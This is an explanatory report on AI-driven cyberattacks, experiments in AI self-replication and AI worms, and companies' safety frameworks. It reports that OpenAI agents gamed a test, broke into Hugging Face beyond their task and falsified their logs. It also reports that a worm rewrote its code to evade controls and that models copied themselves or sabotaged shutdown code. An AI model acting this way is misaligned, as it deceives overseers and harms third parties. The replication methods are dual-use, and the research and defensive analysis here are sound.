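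More than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws had probably been in the software for years. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

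Even if that share holds steady, the number of exploited flaws rises as the total grows. The same share amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total. The number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm, because criminals can use one flaw against thousands of organisations or against a single one.

Official statements about attacks changed quickly during the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that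 experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

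The November statements are compatible. AI-assisted attacks can become more common without an equal rise in the total if hackers use AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Attackers who rely on old, well-known weaknesses also don't need the thousands of flaws that AI has recently found. The NCSC did not publish a count of the attacks, so the size of the rise is unclear.

Many break-ins also don't require Mythos-level ability. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models mostly used basic methods. For organisations with poor security, the danger comes more from ordinary models, which can attempt break-ins cheaply and persistently, than from the most advanced new one.

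Technology failures in November showed how easily people can mistake an accident for an attack. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Officials and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026). AI may have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage, which the US director of national intelligence blamed on work to fix software flaws. Organisations were hurrying to fix the many flaws that AI had found.

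### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Some people expect defenders to gain more because they have better access to the software. A company can search its own source code, often before it releases a product, while an outside attacker may have only the finished program. One fix also protects every customer who installs it. Defenders have made some use of these advantages. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Horne said that the developers of Linux's core had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

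The argument that AI favours attackers is that repairing a flaw takes more work than finding one. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. All the organisations that use the software then have to install the fix, sometimes on machines they cannot easily switch off. AI can speed up several of these tasks, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw that gives useful access.

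As an invented example, suppose a team can repair 50 software flaws a month and used to find 40. If AI raises the number found to 200 and repairs stay at 50, the backlog grows by 150 a month and reaches 900 after half a year, even though the team is repairing more flaws than before. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws and exploit any that the team knows about but has not yet repaired.

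Project Glasswing has run into this problem. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, only about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and they have had little time to act on recent reports. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may struggle to handle so many reports at once.

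Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because it reveals that older versions have a flaw and often roughly where it is. Fang and colleagues showed that even GPT-4 could often exploit a flaw when given a description of it. The record number of fixes in 2026 therefore protects organisations that install them quickly but may put others at greater risk.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He drew on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker can use an agent against thousands of targets and lose little if it makes a mistake. A hospital that let an agent change its own systems would have to consider the risk of it shutting down the wrong one, and several departments might have to agree first.

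In its assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC thought it highly likely that AI tools would enable more governments and criminal groups to break into networks. It also expected the AI systems that organisations install, particularly in critical infrastructure, to become targets. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency still thought AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

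The evidence so far suggests that AI helps attackers more than defenders in the short term, at least when organisations are slow to fix flaws in their software. The long-term effect is less clear. If developers use AI to remove most flaws before releasing software, attackers could find fewer openings than they do now, but the billions of lines of code already in use would take years to repair or replace.

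### Has there been an extreme cyber event?

Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks count as an extreme risk depends partly on the threshold for harm. Shevlane and colleagues suggested tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 1047 would have set the threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The most destructive cyberattack on record, NotPetya, shows how far apart these thresholds are. In 2017, before modern AI models existed, Russian military hackers released a self-spreading program in Ukraine that disabled companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, which is 20 times SB 1047's minimum for damage but well short of hundreds of billions.

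No publicly known cyberattack in which AI played a substantial part has reached either threshold. The 2025 campaign stole information, and the attacks the NCSC reported in November 2026 used familiar weaknesses. Governments and companies sometimes keep serious intrusions secret, but mass casualties or a long power grid failure would be hard to hide. The November outages caused widespread disruption, but they are not known to have been attacks and did not approach the higher threshold.

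An extreme event would probably require an attacker to disrupt services people need to survive, such as electricity, water or hospitals, in many places and for long enough that backup systems failed. Besides taking control of a company's office network, the attacker would need to affect the machinery behind it and keep operators from restoring it by hand. Cooling Tower tested part of this ability, and Mythos Preview's three successes there were on a small network that nobody defended. The NCSC warned in November that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Such attacks could cause far less damage than an extreme event, depending on how quickly operators could restore service.

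## Can AI systems copy themselves and keep running without people?

Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s. Each carries a fixed set of methods for getting in, so it stops spreading once owners repair the flaws it depends on. An AI system could in principle examine an unfamiliar machine, find its own way in, and start a copy of itself that does the same elsewhere. In 2024 no public test had shown an AI system doing this. By late 2026 AI agents had done it on weakly protected test networks, but nobody had shown one surviving for long while people tried to remove it.

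### What was known in 2024

In December 2023 Kinniment and colleagues, whose group at the Alignment Research Center later became METR, published tests of four simple agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave the agents 12 tasks that replication might require, from finding a password among a computer's files to setting up an open-source language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

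METR then considered what might happen if agents gained the missing abilities. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which it published in November 2024, starts with agents that nobody controls, perhaps because someone stole a model's weights or released them openly. The agents earn or steal money, spend it on computing power and run more copies of themselves, until there are enough to cause large-scale damage.

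METR found no decisive barrier to AI systems copying themselves and continuing to run without people. It estimated that agents with 5 per cent of the market for one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They would struggle to buy the best chips openly because they are not legal persons, but they might use front companies or ordinary gaming hardware. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities.

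Much depends on whether the agents are competent, and those of 2024 were nowhere near that level. Human criminals can run the same models and already have identities and bank accounts, so rogue agents would face strong competition for the money.

A month later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models had already crossed the "red line" of self-replication, a danger several governments had named in their statements. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay about the claim, Meta's Llama 3.1 made a running copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90 per cent. The essay pointed out gaps in the statistics and noted that the copies ran on a separate filesystem, which is much easier to reach than somebody else's computer.

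In March 2025 the Fudan group extended the work in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They tested 32 AI systems ten times each, and 11 copied themselves at least once. A model with 123 billion parameters succeeded in 70 per cent of its trials, and one with 14 billion, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in 10 per cent. These rates are rough because each rests on only ten trials. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

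Pan and colleagues defined self-replication as making a separate, working copy on "a target device which it has access to". The systems therefore started with their own weights and a machine they were allowed to use. They had to work out how their own software was put together, install whatever the new machine lacked, and start a copy that would keep running if the original stopped. This takes technical skill, but a competent computer user does something similar when installing a complicated program. The test did not require the systems to steal guarded weights, break into a stranger's computer, pay for hardware or stay hidden.

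This explains much of the apparent conflict with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models and judged the risk of self-replication low. Pan and colleagues argued that the companies might have underestimated their models by using less suitable agent software. That is possible, but the companies were also assessing a wider range of abilities. The Fudan results are good evidence of self-copying but weak evidence of autonomous replication.

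### Testing each ability separately

UK AISI's RepliBench, from April 2025, tested five frontier models on 86 tasks covering four abilities involved in self-replication, from obtaining weights to persistence. Black, Stickland and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. For the hardest version of each task, the figure was 9 of 20. That standard is generous, because a model with only a 7 per cent chance on each try would meet it if the tries were independent. It also doesn't penalise failed tries, whereas an agent that failed nine times at a real bank would probably lose its account.

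In the spring of 2025, the models could rent cloud computers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. They could therefore do much of the technical work of starting a copy, but were weaker at the steps where a company or a machine's owner might stop them.

### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published tests in which agents had no permission to use the target machine. Each agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to get login details, and then install a working model there, along with the agent's software and instructions. The new copy could then attack another machine. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) described the work as reportedly the first known demonstration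 of autonomous self-replication. The Fudan group had claimed self-replication earlier, but its systems had not needed to hack anything.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had succeeded in about 5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The researchers had Claude and GPT install a Qwen model rather than copy themselves, because their own weights stay on their companies' computers.

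If every attack had an 81 per cent chance of success, a chain of three would succeed about 53 per cent of the time. But after Claude's first attack, a Qwen model would have to carry out the next two. The best Qwen model in the study succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, so the chance of completing the chain falls to about 9 per cent, assuming one try at each machine.

That Qwen model's result is in some ways more important than Claude's, because the Qwen model copied its own weights. It is an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip. It also did better than an older Qwen model more than four times its size, which succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts.

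Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* objected that Palisade had made its targets vulnerable on purpose. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported the same criticism. Real companies often have similar flaws, but many also monitor their networks, whereas no one was looking for Palisade's agents.

The critics also pointed out that copying a model creates a lot of network traffic. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 72 minutes. Compressing the model to a quarter of that size would cut the time to 18 minutes but might make the model worse. An ordinary worm can be thousands of times smaller. A security team that watches for unusually large transfers would have a good chance of noticing an AI worm,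 but a household probably would not.

### A worm that devises its own attacks

Palisade tested attacks on one machine after another, while Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested how far an AI worm could spread through a whole network in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026). They ran the worm 15 times on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines, including Windows and Linux servers and internet-connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, and each run lasted seven days without human help. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of its software on 20.4.

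The model succeeded in only 44 per cent of its attempts to take over a machine, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote. But copies on other machines kept attacking, so a machine that withstood one attack was often taken over in a later one. When Guan and colleagues gave the worm public information about flaws that became known only after the model's training, it exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts. An organisation that repairs every flaw known when the worm first appears could therefore still be attacked through flaws that become known later.

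Guan and colleagues made all this easier by planting at least one usable flaw in every machine on the test network and installing no active defences. They also wrote tools for the copying stage, because the model made too many errors when it tried to do that work unaided. With the tools, it installed its software on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over. That success was therefore partly due to the programmers, although a criminal group could write such tools too.

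Another gap in the main runs was that the worm copied its software from machine to machine but not the model that controlled it. The researchers had run the model on a shared set of chips to save hardware. In a separate test with the right hardware attached, the worm installed both the software and the model in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues concluded that self-sustaining AI worms were "no longer theoretical". They had demonstrated each part, but no worm had spread through a network entirely on computing power it had captured.

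In a real network, most machines would lack a chip that can run the model. The worm's copies on these weaker machines are designed to send their requests to a model on a stronger one, and to switch to another if that one fails. In the test, five of the 33 machines represented computers with suitable chips. Defenders could start by finding and isolating the few stronger machines, and the remaining copies could not plan new attacks unless they reached a model elsewhere.

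The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so a criminal version might be harder to detect. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get round security controls inside the test network, without being told to. The researchers had placed the containment controls outside the machines it could reach.

### Cheap household devices

Data-centre chips are expensive, and their owners usually monitor them. On 12 October 2026 Zhou and Freeman described tests at Anthropic of whether AI could spread through much cheaper hardware, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They expected small models to be able to do this within months. AI that spread this way would have no central point that anyone could switch off.

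In one part of their study, they split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and had too little memory to hold the model individually. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly 750 words in 43 minutes. At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to break into one device would take about three days. A copy of the model would also have to capture about 15 more boxes of the same kind before it could run.

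In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. This ability to adapt to different hardware is the main advantage an AI system has over an ordinary worm, whose creators have to prepare it in advance for each kind of device.

The test of the full cycle used eight cloud machines behind a firewall that imitated Android devices. The agent had to find the other machines, copy files to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the smaller open-weight models could do individual steps but couldn't complete the sequence. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent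 in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directed the attack from a separate server (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The devices also had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman called the results an upper bound on real-world success. They wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

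Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher, according to Nolan. He objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had been instructed to spread, and that the targets were unprotected. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, instead took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

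Kurtzer is right that the study did not show a small model replicating. His objection to the instructions is weaker, because researchers have to ask a model to do something to find out whether it can. The missing login is a more serious problem, since getting into a device is often the hardest part. Yet cheap Android boxes are notoriously insecure. Google said in 2025 that a criminal network called BADBOX 2.0 had infected more than 10 million devices running uncertified versions of Android, some before their owners bought them.

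The forecast of "months" assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. At that rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which Zhou and Freeman regard as a rough estimate. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on the test would still have to run on the devices it captured and get into devices that required a login.

Current small models can also make simple mistakes. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. This was an informal trial of a much smaller model than those in Anthropic's study, but a replicator would have to avoid such mistakes over a long series of steps with nobody to correct it.

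### The breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents working together against their developer's wishes took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

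OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents with impossible tasks found traces of other agents in a shared system for installing software. They turned part of that system into a message board. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could pass.

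Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the records it checked.

METR's main findings do not include any agent copying itself. The number of agents on the board grew because more of the agents OpenAI had launched found it. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and activity declined after many of the runs ended on 12 July. One agent became the successor to the board's creator, but OpenAI had started both. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

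The breach is still somewhat relevant to replication. The agents found a channel OpenAI had not meant them to use, divided up the work and tried to hide what they were doing. A replicating system would need all of these skills. But the agents had not captured any computers on which they could continue after OpenAI's runs ended, so they didn't have to work out how to keep themselves running.

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents from its own security tests of Claude, in which the model had internet access. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which did not include the records of one incident from January 2026, and then widened the search to about 481 million. Companies may have missed other incidents, so their reports give a minimum count. Still, no AI system is publicly known to have copied itself onto outside computers and kept running there without people.

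### Which steps researchers have demonstrated

"Replication" meant different things in different tests. In some, the attacking system was more capable than the copy it left behind, or it stayed on a separate machine.

| Test | What directed the work | What it copied | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Open-weight model | The same model and its software | Already granted |
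| Palisade Research, Claude and GPT | Closed model | A Qwen model and the agent software | Through a planted flaw |
| Palisade Research, Qwen | Qwen model | The same model and its software | Through a planted flaw |
| Guan and colleagues, main runs | Open-weight model on shared chips | The agent software only | Through planted flaws |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | Files to run a smaller model | Open port, no login |

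Researchers have clearly shown that some open-weight models can start full working copies of themselves. In Palisade's runs, Qwen also broke into a weakly defended target. Getting the weights is no obstacle for these models because anyone can download them. It may be a large obstacle for closed models, and no public test has shown a model stealing its own weights from a company's real systems.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents can get the resources they need to keep running. Agents have captured computing power on test networks, which takes no money. Buying it openly requires identity checks, which the models in RepliBench had difficulty passing. None of the later tests required an agent to earn its own income.

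Nobody has demonstrated that an AI system can keep itself running long term. Guan and colleagues' worm kept running for a week, but no one was trying to remove it. No one was defending the systems targeted in Palisade's and Anthropic's tests either.

The models that are best at breaking into computer systems are currently also the hardest to copy. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, but its weights are secret, and a model like it needs far more hardware than a television box has. Models that could spread easily are less capable, but this protection weakens as open-weight models improve. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models at hacking.

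### How quickly could copies spread?

Persistence depends on whether copies appear faster than people remove them. Zhou and Freeman expected a household replicator to double in number in "days" but gave no figure. If doubling takes three days, the number of copies grows by about 26 per cent a day (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

If the number of copies doubled every three days and nobody interfered, one copy would become about 1,000 in 30 days and about a million in 60. If defenders removed 10 per cent of the copies at the end of each day, the daily growth factor would fall from 1.26 to about 1.13 (1.26 × 0.9), and the doubling time would rise to about 5.5 days. After 60 days there would be about 1,900 copies.

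To stop growth altogether, defenders would have to remove 1 − 1/1.26 of the copies each day, or about 21 per cent. The necessary rate depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Daily growth without removal | Daily removal that stops growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 50% |
| 3 days | 26% | 21% |
| 7 days | 10% | 9% |

An outbreak can last for months after the number of copies stops growing. If copies would otherwise double every three days but 25 per cent were removed each day, their number would halve about every 12 days. At that rate, a million copies would take around eight months to disappear. Removal would be less effective than this calculation assumes if owners did not fix the flaw the worm used, because cleaned machines could be infected again.

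Real growth would probably be less regular. A replicator would reach the easiest devices first and then slow down as it ran out of them. Guan and colleagues' worm spread roughly linearly at first and then slowed, partly because the network had only 33 machines. It reached about 20 machines in a week, a total that doubling about every day and a half would also produce. That result can't show how fast such a worm would spread across the internet.

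Doubling every few days is slow compared with ordinary worms. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of systems within days. But it relied on one flaw that already had a patch. No single patch would stop an AI worm that can try different flaws on different machines, so defenders would have to keep removing copies for much longer. The slow early growth would give them time to act if they noticed the first few hundred copies.

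### Would a system try to replicate?

The replication tests mostly measured whether systems could copy themselves when told to. The Decoder points out that Palisade's experiment measured whether systems were able to copy themselves, not how likely they were to do so unprompted.

A few experiments have tested whether AI systems tend to copy themselves or resist shutdown. Pan and colleagues gave an AI system an unrelated task and let it discover that people planned to shut it down. In some cases it copied itself without being told to. Futurism describes a similar simulation in which an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it would be shut down. It also mentions experiments in which models sabotaged their shutdown code.

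These experiments show that models can try to copy themselves without being directly asked to. They provide little evidence of how common this would be in ordinary use, because the researchers made copying an obvious option. The situation may also resemble stories about rogue AI in a model's training data, leading the model to continue it as those stories do.

A system might also seek more computing power, or copy itself, to finish a task rather than to survive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train agents to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least appearing to solve them. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to pass a test.

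That possibility is easier to believe than a general wish to survive, since companies have already seen agents break rules to complete tasks. An agent that made copies of itself to pass a test would have little reason to keep them running afterwards. The danger would be greater with an open-ended task, such as earning as much money as possible, because the agent would never finish.

A person could also tell a system to replicate, as the researchers did in these tests. The experts in Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about systems acting on their own. Someone could release a worm built on an open-weight model even if the model had no tendency to replicate. The worm might keep spreading after its author could no longer stop it, or no longer wanted to.

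## Who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release?

The company that built the model usually decides. British and American officials test some of the most capable models by agreement with the developers, but neither country's testing body can order a company to withhold a model. In June 2026, however, the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models by using export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from people abroad who might misuse it.

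### If-then commitments

In their safety frameworks, the companies promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, they will delay it until a certain safeguard is in place. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, illustrated such a condition in 2024 with a model that could act as an expert adviser, giving a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

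The "then" part requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer that cannot ensure both should not release the model or even store it.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a promise. Someone who thinks the ability will appear next year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never appear is agreeing to little more than testing.

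The hard part is finding out whether the "if" has come true. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would ask people without expertise to build a real weapon, give half of them the model, and compare the results. A laboratory trial with harmless substitutes, like the one by Active Site, comes closest but takes months. Companies therefore rely mostly on quick tests, such as biology questions, that are easier than the task they worry about. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task, but passing doesn't show that it can, so quick tests are most useful while models are weak. A company can leave a safety margin by adding safeguards when a model comes near the threshold, instead of waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

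By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks most often covered the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

### How the thresholds differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The table summarizes these thresholds, using version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

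| Company | Help with known biological weapons | Help with new biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need for a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | At Critical, exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
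| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not a separate threshold | A threshold for misuse that could cause severe harm |

Google DeepMind's threshold for known weapons depends on expected harm, while the other two, which look similar, describe what a person could do with the model. A company applying a harm threshold has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how bad the results would be, which is much harder to test than whether a novice can finish a task.

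Companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from measuring each model only against its predecessor, which can hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each new model made a novice 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the last one did. Each increase might look small, but after six models the novice's chance would have nearly tripled.

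Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold is surprising, because its best-known decision to hold back a model, keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, was about hacking. The policy's list of changes since its rewrite that February does not mention adding or removing a cyber threshold, so the company seems to have relied on its judgement at the time rather than an if-then commitment. A company can be more careful than its framework requires, but outsiders then have no written standard for predicting what it will do with the next model.

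### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how the process works when a model reaches a high threshold. In early August 2026, while the company was still developing the model, internal tests showed large gains in programming and hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

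Because Critical safeguards apply during development, OpenAI had to act before it had finished measuring the model's capabilities. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the weights and paused internal work that didn't meet the new standard. It also began to monitor everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported larger delays. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, so the framework was not the only cause.

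Under the new monitoring, detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examined the model's actions and available reasoning. When the investigators found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff received an urgent alert. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity being monitored. Before the changes, OpenAI had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools.

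OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, and then to extend access to more defenders. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, and said that OpenAI had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

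The process led to expensive precautions. It also let OpenAI judge for itself that the safeguards were good enough and release a model at the highest level of danger in its framework, less than a month after first suspecting the problem. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the release only of models rated "medium" or below. But that rating took safeguards into account, so the old rule might also have permitted the release if OpenAI had judged the safeguards equally effective.

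### What happened to autonomous replication

Replication was more prominent in the first frameworks than it is now. Anthropic's September 2023 policy made it a trigger for a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). OpenAI's December 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy", whose upper levels included a model that could survive and replicate without human help. In May 2024 Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware.

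In October 2024, five months after governments had named autonomous replication in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, Anthropic stopped treating it as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. Replication became a "checkpoint", at which the company would test a model further and speed up work on those safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, the company had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for ASL-3. In the same month, Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research.

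None of the four thresholds in the July 2026 policy covers autonomous replication. The closest one concerns AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It applies mainly to AI working inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with the training of its successors.

OpenAI moved replication to a lower tier in April 2025. Its framework now separates "tracked categories", which have thresholds and required safeguards, from "research categories", for which the company is still working out the threats and the tests. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* lists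 replication among the abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet these criteria.

Replication fits the last criterion well, since people might never remove all the copies. The difficulty of measuring it was a stronger reason not to track it, but that reason has weakened. UK AISI published RepliBench in the same month as OpenAI's framework, and researchers built several more tests in 2026. OpenAI could still argue that a running copy does little harm by itself.

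Google DeepMind also no longer has a replication threshold. METR's comparison lists weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment for version 3.0 of its framework. Of the twelve companies compared, only Magic, a small developer of programming models, treated replication as a separate threat. A few others covered it indirectly under "loss of control" or "advanced autonomy". OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control, which it defines partly as being unable to shut a model down reliably.

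The change affects today's risk less than it might seem, because the models that have copied themselves in tests are open-weight, and a threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI can't affect those. A closed model would have to steal its own weights, which the companies already protect against theft. But protections against outsiders may not stop a model that works inside the company with its own login details. Without a threshold, a company also has no published commitment about what it would do if a model passed a full replication test.

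### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to stop training or releasing a model if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it does not promise to take the industry-wide measures if its competitors don't.

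One reason was that the test results were hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most quick tests but the risk was neither clearly low nor clearly high. Longer laboratory studies had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time a study was finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but few were persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

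Anthropic's other reasons were cost and competition. It had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards, first used in May 2025, at a reasonable cost, but stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to protect weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and expects that doing so would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

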